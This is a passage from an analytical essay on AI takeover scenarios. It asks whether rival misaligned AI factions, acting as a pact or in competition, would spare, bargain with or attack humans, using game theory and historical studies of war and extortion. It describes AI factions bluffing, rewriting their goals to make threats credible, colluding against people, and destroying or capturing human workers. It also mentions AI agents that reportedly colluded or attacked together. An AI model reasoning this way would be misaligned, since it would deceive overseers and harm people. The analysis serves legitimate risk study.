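Members may also lie about what they want. Critch warns that a party can get a deal to give its preferences more weight by exaggerating how well it would do without one. The others can also exploit a member's concern for humans by demanding concessions in return for sparing people.

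Suppose A cares about humans and B doesn't. B pretends to want them dead so that A will give it resources to leave them alone. B thinks A is equally likely to be willing to give up a millionth of the bloc's resources or only a hundred-millionth. B asks for the millionth because, even with a half chance of refusal, that gets it 50 times as much on average as asking for the hundred-millionth, which A would always accept. Half the time, A isn't willing to give up that much, and people die even though sparing them would have taken only a billionth of the bloc's resources.

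If the factions could inspect each other's goals, B's bluff would fail, but B would also learn how much A was willing to give up. And if B could rewrite its own goals, it wouldn't have to bluff. Before the talks began, it could make itself actually want people dead. A could respond as the AI does in Miller and colleagues' story, by giving itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail and letting the others see the change. If B saw this in time, it would have no reason to make the threat. If each changed its goals before learning what the other had done, A would refuse to give in and B might carry out its threat.

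This kind of bargaining is more dangerous in a division than in a full merger, because after a merger no separate faction is left to threaten people on the others' behalf. But the factions bargain before they merge, and their successor would carry out whatever they agreed.

### Concern for something else

Soares's worry that an AI might care about something that only resembles humans applies to every member of a pact. Suppose that only one in five of the systems that seem to care about people would want today's people to survive. A random victor's chance of sparing them then drops from 30 to 6 percent, while a pact of five has a 27 percent chance of containing at least one system that wants to spare them. The pact's chance is still more than four times as high, but people would probably die either way.

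Members that care about humans in a distorted way might oppose a member that wanted to leave people as they are. One might want to replace people with an improved version that never suffers, and another might want to rewire them to approve of the AI. A rough survey of the bloc's values would count both as caring. But in a sum of utilities, their preferences would count against people's survival in their present form, whereas an indifferent member's would not. A bloc in which most members had such distorted concern could therefore be harder for one good member to sway than a bloc that mostly didn't care.

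## Does rivalry between AI systems give humans leverage?

If no AI faction cares about people, or the one that does loses its influence, people need to offer something the factions want. An AI that has no rivals and can run its economy by itself doesn't need people for anything, but two rival AIs might, because each could benefit from human help against the other.

### A few friends among many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's first argument for having several AI powers is that some of them may care about people. In their example, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, so about a tenth of a large population would share them. They think people may survive as long as these advocates reach a critical mass.

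People's chance of being protected depends heavily on how large that critical mass is. If one aligned system is enough, ten systems give people about a 65 percent chance. If three of the ten must be aligned, the chance is only about 7 percent, which is worse than the 10 percent they would get from a single ruler. Adding systems wouldn't help if the required share stayed the same, because about ten in a hundred would be aligned and the chance of getting thirty is practically zero. A large population is therefore much safer than a single ruler if clearly less than a tenth of the systems can protect everyone, and much more dangerous if protection takes clearly more than a tenth.

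Training the systems in similar ways would weaken this argument, as it weakens the case for a pact. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect the mistakes in different systems' values to be mostly unrelated. If there were a 50 percent chance that all ten systems turned out the same way, the chance that at least one was friendly would fall from 65 to 38 percent.

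Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that, if lasting war is likely enough, gambling once on a single ruler might be safer. Suppose that gamble gave people a 10 percent chance of survival. Suppose also that several powers would protect people while at peace, but each year brought a 1 percent chance of a war that killed everyone. After about 230 years under several powers, people's chance of still being alive would drop below 10 percent. If the yearly chance of such a war were 5 percent, this would take 45 years.

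### What people could offer

If every AI system is misaligned, humans can't hope to have friends among them. Humans might still join a coalition, as small states do, but a coalition partner has to contribute something. Humans might do work that machines can't yet do. They might control things the factions need, such as factories or territory. Or they might be just strong enough to decide which faction wins.

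Rivalry makes human help valuable to an AI for the same reason that it makes sparing people dangerous. Suppose workers refuse to run the power plants, which stops an AI's growth for a month. An AI bloc without rivals would lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever reach, so it could wait until it had robots to replace the workers. A faction in an even race, with strength doubling every 30 days, would lose a sixth of the prize. It would have good reason to offer the workers a lot, even if it cared nothing about them.

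If human workers on both sides went on strike together, each AI faction could gain by settling with its own workers first. But the factions could also agree that neither would settle. They would then stay evenly matched, and the strike would hurt them as little as it would hurt a single bloc. The workers' leverage therefore depends on the factions failing to cooperate even on this, and on workers under different factions staying united. A faction might also threaten its workers instead of paying them, and its rival might attack them because they are useful.

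Owning a factory gives people less leverage than being able to work in one, because an AI can seize the factory. Suppose a chip factory is worth 2 percent of the prize to faction A, and that A would lose half a percent by seizing it. A then has no reason to give people more than half a percent for it. If they could credibly threaten to wreck the factory before A took it, they could ask for almost the full 2 percent. Rivalry helps here too, since faction B might defend the factory to keep A from getting it. Similarly, a faction may trade for passage through people's territory or for keeping a rival out of it, but only if conquering it would be harder. Once people hand over a factory or land, they also lose the leverage it gave them, whereas workers can still refuse to work the next day.

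### Tipping the balance

Humans could also have leverage just because the factions are closely matched. Suppose two AI factions each have a strength of 45, humans have a strength of 10, and any coalition with more than half of the total controls everything. Neither faction can win alone, but any two parties can win together. Humans are therefore as useful to a coalition as either faction, although they are less than a quarter as strong.

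The Shapley value measures this kind of power. Here, a party's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival creates a majority when the three parties join a coalition one at a time in random order. The second party to join always creates the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

Humans can lose that third quickly. If the two AI factions merge, they have a strength of 90 and don't need anyone else, so the humans' value falls to zero. The same happens if one faction grows past 50, even if the two remain enemies. For example, if the AI factions' strengths shift from 49 and 41 to 51 and 39 while the humans stay at 10, the humans' value drops from a third to zero.

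Humans may not act as one party, either. If one group of people has a strength of 6 and another has 4, the first can still give either AI a majority, so it keeps the whole third. The second group can't change the result, so its value is zero. A government with missiles might get a good deal for itself while most people get nothing.

The example also greatly overstates the leverage of a very weak humanity. If each AI had a strength of 49.995 and humans had 0.01, the humans would still have a Shapley value of one third, because joining either AI would create a majority of 50.005. This makes sense in a parliament, where a bare majority is enough to win a vote, but in a war, a side with a strength of 50.005 would beat one with 49.995 barely more than half the time.

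A contest function is more realistic. Suppose a coalition's value is its chance of defeating everyone outside it, and that this chance is proportional to its strength. Each party's Shapley value is then its share of the total strength. The humans' Shapley value is a tenth if their strength is 10 and one ten-thousandth if it is 0.01. Setting *m* to 3, which makes the contest more decisive, hardly changes either value.

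Even one ten-thousandth of an AI's resources might be plenty, because an AI in full control could keep people alive with about a billionth. But sparing them during the war may slow the AI down. If strength doubles every 30 days, help from humans with a strength of 10 makes up for about 11 days of delay if they would otherwise stay out of the war, and about 22 days if they would otherwise join the rival. Being able to change sides therefore roughly doubles the delay they can ask the AI to accept. Help from humans with a strength of 0.01, who would otherwise stay out, makes up for only about 12 minutes.

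An AI could instead promise to spare people after the war, when it would lose much less by doing so. But by then it would no longer need them. This is a commitment problem, which people would struggle to solve if they can't check what the AI intends. Their best hope might be that the winner keeps its word because doing so takes so little, or because it wants other AI systems to trust it.

### Getting to the table

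AI factions may also make a deal that leaves people out before people can use whatever leverage they have. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that this is how the powerful usually treat the weak. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, and ruthless executives side with each other against outsiders. He thinks this can happen without loyalty, because the powerful can talk to each other faster and more often. That gives them more chances to defend their interests, and the terms gradually shift in their favor.

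Ruthenis imagines someone from a pre-industrial tribe who offers to help one of two rival industrial nations trap the other. The offer is sensible and the tribe asks for little in return, so the nation considers it. But its envoys meet their rivals many times before they next meet the tribe. They hint at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute, and the rivals grow suspicious, which makes the trap less useful. Eventually the rivals make a better offer, and the two nations turn on the tribe together.

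No deal in the coalition example is stable, because the party left out can always offer someone a better split. If the two AI factions agree to split everything equally, the humans can offer one of them 60 percent and keep 40. The other faction can then offer that one 70 percent and keep 30. A lot therefore depends on who can close a deal first. If the AI factions can answer each other in seconds and build a joint successor in a day, while humans need a week to approve an offer, the humans will probably end up with nothing, despite their Shapley value of one third.

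AI systems might not have to talk to coordinate. Ruthenis expects very good reasoners to think alike, which would make it easier for them to predict each other. He compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without planning it. A third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story and looks like a liar.

One commenter replies that this depends on how developers build the systems. A service could give an AI one small task at a time, without telling it who sent the task, and erase its memory afterward. The AI would then have little chance to negotiate with anyone. The commenter doesn't claim that this is foolproof, and there is some reason to doubt it, because supposedly isolated OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together.

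The commenter who expects partly aligned and misaligned AIs to form rival coalitions thinks Ruthenis attacks a weak version of the case for rivalry. The commenter compares the coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and expects that Germany and Japan would have fought each other if they had won. The commenter also rejects Ruthenis's history, arguing that colonial powers mostly raced each other and that some Indigenous nations fared much better than others, partly because of which power they sided with. Ruthenis asks how often playing both sides left the colonized better off, and the commenter doesn't claim that it generally did.

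This reply gives humans a role in the coalition, but only by assuming that some of the systems are partly on their side. If none are, the coalition has no shared concern to form around. The comparison with the Allies also doesn't quite fit, because they included Stalin's Soviet Union, and a common enemy seems to have held them together better than shared values did.

Bayesian Investor takes an intermediate position. Bayesian Investor expects AI systems to cooperate better with each other than with people, and observes that the checks and balances in the US constitution work only because politicians have limited ability to collude, but doubts that AI systems with roughly human intelligence will be able to merge their goals. Evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, and developers probably won't select AI systems for the same skill. So there could be a period in which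 people still had enough bargaining power to get some of their values into a merged goal. No one knows how long that period would last or how much people would get.

### What rulers gave their soldiers

Human rulers have sometimes needed people whose wishes they could otherwise have ignored. In the world wars, governments needed millions of soldiers. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilizing so many people led to demands for higher taxes on the rich. In the countries that mobilized for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920. In comparable countries that didn't mobilize, it rose from 10 to 17 percent. These figures come from a later book by Scheve and Stasavage, which Hemel reviews in *Taxation as Compensation*.

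The cost of the war doesn't seem to explain this by itself. Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*, a summary of the project, reports that the lowest tax rates in several European countries hardly changed while the highest often rose at least fourfold. Democracy doesn't seem to explain it either, because top rates didn't rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Juliana Londoño Vélez studied a large sample of developed countries and also credits mass war, meaning war in which more than 2 percent of the population served, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

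Scheve and Stasavage think governments raised these taxes because mass war made a new fairness argument persuasive, that a state drafting young men should also tax the rich more heavily. Among the tax fairness claims they counted in the British Parliament, arguments that higher taxes would make up for some other unfairness rose from less than 6 percent before the First World War to 62 percent during it. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more, because ordinary families could supply young men in numbers the rich couldn't and could therefore demand more in return.

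The taxes are some evidence that people could win concessions from an AI that doesn't care about them if Hemel is right, but very little evidence if fairness was what mattered, since fairness wouldn't move an indifferent AI. There is some evidence that need alone wasn't enough. In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says that democracies raised taxes on the rich in response to mass mobilization much more than other countries did. Voters had a way to make the state give them what it owed, but people under AI factions probably wouldn't.

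Concessions were also smaller where the war had destroyed more. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* compares 20 developed economies and finds some evidence that countries with badly damaged physical capital raised taxes on the rich much less, because they wanted money for rebuilding. An AI faction whose factories had been destroyed might put rebuilding ahead of its promises to people.

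Military service may also have won men the right to vote. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni argue that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to make an effort, so an elite that needs them has a reason to share power. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested the link between conscription and voting rights with worldwide data from the early nineteenth century onward. Their main sample includes 47 cases in which a country gave the vote to more men. Conscription made this more likely, but only during wars.

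They considered whether governments had traded votes for service or had feared a revolt by armed men. They expected the danger of revolt to be greatest just after a war, when soldiers come home, and to lead to other democratic reforms. The results fit a trade better, since conscription had no effect on other reforms or on votes for women, whom states rarely drafted. If AI factions made similar trades, they might treat the people they need well, such as power plant engineers, and ignore everyone else.

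### When the need goes away

Great powers needed mass armies for about a century. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and attributed both the beginning and the end of this need mainly to technology. Before railways, an army of millions would soon have starved, because it could neither live off the land nor bring enough food from home. France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war in 1859. After 1859, great powers at war had about 2 million more soldiers on average than before. The share of their population in the military rose by about two percentage points, which is more than the average share in the eighteenth century.

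Precision weapons then let countries destroy distant targets without sending a large army. After 1970, the share of people in the military fell back to about its pre-1859 level. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this decline than about the earlier rise, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

Taxes on the rich also fell, but not at the same time as armies shrank. The top income tax rate in the United States stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam. Hemel points out that neither his theory nor Scheve and Stasavage's explains this well. Scheve doesn't expect such high rates to return, because he thinks future wars are more likely to rely on drones and professional soldiers than on mass armies.

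The votes lasted longer. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it had stopped drafting. Unlike a tax rate, a vote gives people some power to defend it. By the same reasoning, people with temporary leverage over AI factions should probably ask for something that stays useful after the leverage is gone, such as control over weapons or computing power, rather than a promise of good treatment. But the British and American governments still needed their voters as workers and taxpayers after the draft ended, while an AI that had automated its whole economy wouldn't need people's labor or taxes.

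Machines haven't replaced human soldiers or workers yet. *War and Democratic Struggle* (2023) observes that mass-mobilization war has returned even to Europe. In 2026, AI agents can write software and break into computer networks, but people still build and repair the data centers they run on and the power plants and chip factories that supply those data centers, so AI factions that went to war now would need electricians and miners more than programmers.

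The need for human workers would shrink as robots improved. Suppose human workers account for 30 percent of a faction's strength. If they all walked out, its chance of winning an even contest would fall from 50 to about 41 percent. Once robots had taken over nine tenths of their work, a walkout would lower the chance by less than one percentage point. A faction at war has a strong reason to automate quickly, because until it does, its workers could help its rival win by changing sides.

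## When does being useful make a population a target?

If an AI faction relies on human workers, its rival has a reason to attack them, because removing them would weaken the faction. In a close war, that could decide who wins. An AI bloc without rivals would have no enemy to weaken this way, so the rivalry that was supposed to give people leverage also creates this danger.

The denial motive is the wish to keep a rival from using something. A faction with this motive would attack people on purpose even if it had nothing against them, whereas an indifferent faction would harm them only as a side effect of its industry.

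### Capture, destroy or leave alone

Suppose factions A and B each have a strength of 45, and a human population working for B adds another 10 to B's side. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, A has a 45 percent chance. Destroying the population would raise A's chance to 50 percent. Capturing it and putting it to work would raise A's chance to 55 percent. A therefore gains 5 percentage points by denying B the workers and another 5 by using them itself.

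Let *d* be the gain from denial and *u* the gain from use. Let *C* be what A loses by capturing the population and holding it, and *D* what A loses by destroying it. Capture is worth *d* + *u* − *C* to A, destruction is worth *d* − *D*, and leaving people alone is worth nothing. A prefers capture to destruction when

*u* > *C* − *D*.

A gets the gain from denial either way, so that gain doesn't affect this choice, but it can lead A to attack people A would otherwise have ignored. The table shows three cases with invented losses, measured in percentage points of A's chance of winning.

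| Population | *C* | *D* | Net gain from capture | Net gain from destruction | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to take and hold | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | Capture |
| Hard to hold | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Destroy |
| Well defended | 12 | 6 | −2 | −1 | Leave alone |

B has a reason to defend its workers, since it would lose 5 points if A destroyed them and 10 if A captured them. A strong enough defense would move people into the last row. But if B can't stop A from capturing them, B also has a denial motive, because destroying its own workers before A arrives would leave it with a 50 percent chance of winning instead of 45. A retreating faction could therefore be a danger to the people who work for it.

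### If robots can take over within weeks

How much A gains from using the workers depends on how long A would need them, while how much it gains from denying them to B depends on how long B would need them. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and A deprives B of workers it can't grow without until robots replace them three weeks later. If strength doubles every 30 days, A ends up about 1.6 times as strong as B, and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent. If strength doubles only once a year, A's chance rises to just 51 percent. People who can be replaced within weeks are therefore much safer in a slow contest than in a fast one.

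When robots can quickly replace human workers, capturing a population also becomes less attractive than destroying it. B loses the labor immediately either way, but A needs time to put captured people to work. If that takes two weeks and A's own robots will be ready in three, A gets one week of labor and then has to guard and feed people it no longer needs.

The most dangerous time may be when one faction (A) has automated and the other (B) hasn't. A would gain nothing from using the workers, but B would still need them, so A would deny B the workers in whatever way set A back least. Once both factions have automated, neither has a reason to attack people to deprive the other of their labor, but people also lose any leverage they had.

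### Civilians who supply an army

Human wars offer some evidence that armies attack civilians because they help the enemy. Guerrillas often depend on local people for food and shelter. Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist quoted in Political Violence at a Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), points out that these supporters cannot hide or defend themselves. Some governments have therefore found it easier to attack them than to fight the guerrillas.

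*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) tested this idea on 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when local people actively supported the guerrillas or when the guerrillas posed a major military threat. We would expect this pattern if governments were responding to the denial motive, which is stronger when civilians contribute more and the war is more closely contested.

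The killing could also cause the support, rather than the reverse, because people may turn to the guerrillas for protection after a government starts killing civilians. The data have problems too. *Civilized Barbarism* objects that the study pools colonial wars with other kinds without considering what was distinctive about them. Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist who studies civil wars, argues more broadly in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars* (2004) that most accounts of such killing come from observers in cities, although most civil wars take place in the countryside. In his own research in Greece, he found several massacres that historians had never recorded.

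Some officers have stated the choice between capture and destruction almost as a rule. Roger Trinquier, a French colonel who advised on the wars in Vietnam and Algeria, wrote in 1961 that an army should destroy or bring in anything guerrillas could use, including crops and houses. In the passage de Waal quotes in *From the Colonial War Handbooks*, he wanted the army to move the inhabitants out and leave the area uninhabitable. He needed to keep the guerrillas from getting the inhabitants' labor, even though he didn't need it himself.

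### Desperation and conquest

Governments also attack civilians in wars between states. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) analyzed interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 and found two main causes of these attacks. In long wars of attrition, states become desperate to win and to reduce their own losses. In wars of annexation, they want the land without its inhabitants, who could threaten the invading army during the war and rebel afterward.

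Downes developed the argument in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), with case studies that include the Boer War, the blockade of Germany in the First World War and the Palestine War. He concludes that democracies were especially likely to attack civilians when they were desperate. They didn't aim at civilians in the 1991 Gulf War or the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he attributes to quick victories over much weaker opponents.

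The Allied bombing of Germany, another case in the book, shows how a state can treat workers as a war resource. In February 1942, the British government told its bomber force to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Weeks later, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, argued that bombing could drive about a third of Germany's people from their homes. The bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. German arms production still rose until mid-1944, although it might have risen faster otherwise.

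Attacks on civilians often fail in other wars too. *Why we kill*, a Journalist's Resource summary of a 2014 review by Valentino, reports that large-scale indiscriminate violence generally doesn't seem to work in the long run. Heavy bombing usually makes people angrier at the attacker than at their own government. But indiscriminate violence can sometimes defeat an insurgency, and Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* uses Britain's campaign against the Boers to study when it does.

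AI factions might have weaker reasons to attack civilians than these states did. A desperate state often hopes that civilian suffering will make the enemy government give up, but harming people would pressure a faction that didn't care about them only by depriving it of their labor. If B did care about people, A could pressure B by threatening them, even if they did no useful work.

Other differences are worse for people. The democracies in Downes's study had norms against killing civilians and abandoned them under pressure. A faction that never had such norms could kill civilians without first becoming desperate. Annexation can also make people targets even if they aren't useful. An AI faction that wanted a region for its power plants might see the inhabitants only as possible saboteurs, especially if it couldn't spare the means to guard them during a war.

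### Who controls the ground

*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) summarizes Kalyvas's 2006 theory of where civilians die within a war. Armed groups want civilians to help them and not their rivals. They may punish individuals for what they did (selective violence) or punish people for who they are or where they live (indiscriminate violence). To punish selectively, a group usually needs local people to inform on each other, and few will do so if the other side can retaliate.

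He divides territory into five zones, from full control by one side, through three contested zones, to full control by the other. He expects a group to use selective violence most where it is mostly but not completely in control, and indiscriminate violence where it has the least control. He tested this in the Greek Civil War, and later with Matthew Kocher on US military data about Vietnamese hamlets. Selective killing by the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas, was much more common in hamlets they mostly controlled than in any others. Their opponents' bombing and shelling was heaviest in hamlets completely under Vietcong control.

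People who belonged entirely to one side were therefore most exposed to indiscriminate attack by the other. Kalyvas thinks such violence tends to backfire because it drives survivors to the rival for protection, provided the rival can offer any. He argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that groups use it anyway because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. An AI faction would have less reason to worry about driving people to its rival if they could contribute little to the war. But it might be able to find the few people who mattered most to its rival without informers, and leave the rest alone. There is some precedent in one Colombian city, where paramilitaries got most of their information from guerrilla defectors and could kill selectively even in areas the guerrillas nearly controlled.

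Kalyvas also reviews research on how competition affects armed groups' treatment of civilians. Claire Metelits argues that insurgents show restraint while they alone control local resources but become more coercive when rivals appear, although her evidence is more anecdotal than systematic. Jennifer Ziemke's detailed data from Angola suggest that groups abuse civilians more when they lose ground, probably to frighten them out of changing sides. This weakens the leverage argument. Workers can bargain with a faction because they might leave for its rival, but that possibility also gives the faction a reason to terrorize them.

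Other research in the review is more encouraging. Jeremy Weinstein argues that rebel groups with few resources, which have to rely on local people, treat civilians better than rich groups do. He and Macartan Humphreys found support for a version of this in Sierra Leone. But he attributes the difference to opportunists who join rich groups and abuse civilians, and an AI faction made up of copies of one system would have no such recruits.

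### Would AI factions bother?

A has little reason to deny B people's help if they contribute little. With strength doubling every 30 days, A would accept a setback of only about 12 minutes to remove humans with 0.01 percent of the total strength from B's side. If humans had 10 percent and each AI had 45 percent, A would accept a setback of almost nine days. So as people's labor gives them more leverage, it also puts them in more danger.

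A might also find it easier to win people over than to kill them. It could offer B's workers better treatment if they switched sides, which would gain A 10 points instead of 5 if the workers had a strength of 10. Capture by persuasion is probably the best hope for the leverage argument, because it makes people more valuable alive to both sides. It works best for people who can move, such as engineers, and less well for those who run a power plant deep in B's territory, whom A might be unable to bring over.

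Having more factions makes it more likely that at least one will benefit from killing people. In its notes on fatalities, Redwood Research makes this point about a world with many rogue AI systems. If each faction independently had a 10 percent chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be 19 percent with two factions and 65 percent with ten. The other factions might want people alive but be unable to protect them.

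### Does neutrality help?

A population that refuses to work for either side is protected from the denial motive only while both AIs expect it to stay neutral. Suppose each AI again has a strength of 45. If A is sure that people will stay neutral, it gains nothing by destroying them. But if A thinks B has a 50 percent chance of capturing them, destroying them first would raise A's chance of winning by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and capturing them first would raise it by 7.5. B can reason the same way about A.

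Norway was neutral in the spring of 1940, but Germany shipped some of its Swedish iron ore through a Norwegian port. Britain laid mines in Norwegian waters to block the ore ships, and Germany invaded the next day, partly to protect its supply. Sweden, which sold the ore, stayed out of the war.

Supplying both sides equally might be safer than supplying neither. If people added 5 to each faction's strength, A would have no reason to destroy them, because A would lose as much as B, though it could still gain 5 points by capturing them all. That would change once A's robots could replace its human workers and B's couldn't. Destroying the population would then raise A's chance of winning from 50 to about 53 percent.

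Kalyvas finds relatively little violence in fully contested areas. In his theory, people there are safer because neither side can get enough information about them, whether or not they are neutral. Legal protection doesn't seem to help much. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than other states, even when both sides had signed. The study is about enemy civilians, so it is only indirect evidence about neutral ones.

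Looking harmless may protect people better than a formal status. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) found that governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of the major popular uprisings it examined, but that the risk was lower for nonviolent movements that received no material aid from abroad. By analogy, refusing weapons and supplies from every AI faction might make people safer. But rulers facing a peaceful crowd also have to worry that their soldiers will change sides rather than shoot, and an AI faction whose forces are all copies of itself may not have that worry.

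## Are people better off facing a cartel or competing powers?

A faction that can dominate people might still want to keep taking something from them, such as labor or electricity. People living under such factions would be affected by whether the factions compete or work together. Economists have studied the same question with monopolies, corrupt officials and armed gangs, and their answer depends on whether people can choose which one to deal with or have to deal with all of them.

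### Three ways to collect a toll

Suppose travelers value a trip at different amounts, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the total toll is *P*, the share of them who travel is

*Q* = 1 − *P*.

Suppose also that collecting the toll costs nothing. A single collector earns *P*(1 − *P*) and sets the toll at 1/2 to maximize this, so half of the travelers make the trip.

With a second collector farther along the same road, everyone has to pay two tolls. If one collector charges *r*, the other earns most by charging (1 − *r*)/2. When both do this, each charges 1/3. The total toll rises to 2/3, and only a third of the travelers make the trip. Each collector ignores the income the other loses when a higher toll keeps people at home.

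If the two collectors are on rival roads instead, each traveler pays only one of them. At a toll of 1/2 on both roads, they would share the traffic and earn 1/8 each. But a collector who cut the toll to 0.49 would get all the traffic and earn about 1/4. The other would have to cut its toll too, and tolls would fall toward zero.

In the table, the travelers' gain is what their trips are worth to them minus what they pay.

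| Arrangement | Total toll | Share who travel | Collectors' total income | Travelers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival roads | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1/2 |
| One collector | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Two collectors on one road | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/18 |

If the two collectors on one road merged, the travelers' gain would more than double, and the collectors would earn more too. If two rival roads merged, travelers would lose three quarters of their gain. More collectors on one road would make things worse. Ten would charge 10/11 in total, and only one traveler in eleven would go.

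Rivalry doesn't always push the toll to zero. If each of the two rivals decides how many travelers to admit, rather than what to charge, the toll settles at 1/3. Rivals can also collude, as Anthropic's AI agents did in the simulated market, and then travelers pay 1/2 again.

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, applied this reasoning to bribes, arguing that corruption is very high under weak governments that don't control their own agencies. Someone who needs several permits to build a house is like a traveler on a road with several toll collectors, because each official can ask for too much. If two offices can issue the same permit, the builder can go to the one that asks for the smaller bribe. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* mentions the idea that corruption did less damage in Communist Russia than it did afterward, because someone at the top limited the officials' demands.

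### Truckers in Aceh

*The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) tested the theory in Aceh, an Indonesian province where soldiers and police collected bribes at roadside checkpoints. Surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. Drivers spent an average of about $40 per trip on bribes and protection, or 13 percent of the trip's cost.

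A peace agreement had just ended a 30-year civil war, and the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh. On one of the two routes in the study, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 to fewer than 3. That route continued into North Sumatra, a neighboring province that the withdrawal didn't affect. For each 1 percent drop in the number of checkpoints on the route, officers in North Sumatra raised the average bribe at their checkpoints by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

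If all the officers had set prices together, the remaining checkpoints would have made up the whole loss, with a 1 percent increase for each 1 percent drop. Most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. But a separate comparison of districts within Aceh fits better with officers each setting their own price.

Olken and Barron estimate that removing 80 percent of the checkpoints reduced what drivers paid at them by only about 51 percent. That is still a much larger drop than the toll model predicts. In the model, going from 90 collectors to 18 lowers the total toll by about 4 percent.

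One possible reason for the difference is that the officers feared a backlash that would close all the checkpoints. That fear may have been justified, since the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter after the researchers presented early results at a press conference. An officer who sets his own price considers only the income he would lose in a backlash, whereas someone in charge of every checkpoint would consider the income lost at all of them. So as long as people can still seriously harm AI systems, a bloc would have more reason than any single faction to stop its members from provoking people.

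The officers also charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo. A collector who knew what each trip was worth to the traveler could charge just under that amount, so everyone would still travel but gain almost nothing. An AI bloc could probably get much closer to this than a soldier at a checkpoint, by working out how little each person needs to keep working. Large numbers of people might then survive, but only at bare subsistence.

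### Bandits who stay

The toll model leaves out the future, which matters a lot to whoever collects the tolls. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, distinguishes roving bandits, who rob a village and move on, from stationary bandits, who stay and tax it. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army drove off.

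A stationary bandit takes less now because he expects to collect later. Suppose a ruler can either collect 5 a year in taxes from a village or seize all its tools and seed, which are worth 30, and get nothing afterward. If rivals have a 5 percent chance of driving him out each year, he can expect to collect 100 in taxes, so he leaves the tools and seed alone. If the chance is 20 percent, he can expect only 25, so he seizes everything at once. In Olson's theory, a ruler who has no reason to think about the future behaves like a roving bandit.

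The stationary bandit is still self-interested. He sets taxes at whatever level brings in the most money, and he pays for roads or order only while they add to his income. If he takes a third of what people earn, he stops spending once an extra dollar would add less than three dollars to their earnings. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but a rancher also decides when to slaughter them.

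In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that such rulers maximize profit as businesses do, citing Stalin and Mao. A misaligned AI might pursue its goals more consistently than either of them, but those goals may have little to do with how well people live or how much they produce.

Some good evidence for Olson's theory comes from eastern Congo, where the state had lost control of large areas. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, reconstructed the history of armed groups in 650 mining sites and villages since 1995. The data depend on what people remembered, although surveyors spent a week in each village comparing accounts.

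In 2000, the release of a new PlayStation pushed the price of coltan, a mineral used in it, from $90 to $590 per kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and protected the miners. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, the groups sold work permits instead of taxing output, and they settled in the villages where miners' families lived. One group that controlled 108 villages took a census so that it could tax every adult, and it punished theft.

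Households became better off when the group in charge was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but not when it came from outside. So a secure monopoly didn't help people by itself. The group's tie to the population seems to have mattered, and a misaligned AI might lack one.

Establishing a monopoly was also violent. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, when these areas suddenly became more valuable to control.

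In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a military operation made it impossible for rebels to go on taxing villages, the rebels began to plunder them instead. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues conclude that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only when they expect to keep collecting taxes for a long time.

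An attack on an AI faction could endanger the people who live under it, even if the attacker is friendlier to them, because the faction that controls them would have less reason to leave them anything.

### Breaking up a criminal monopoly

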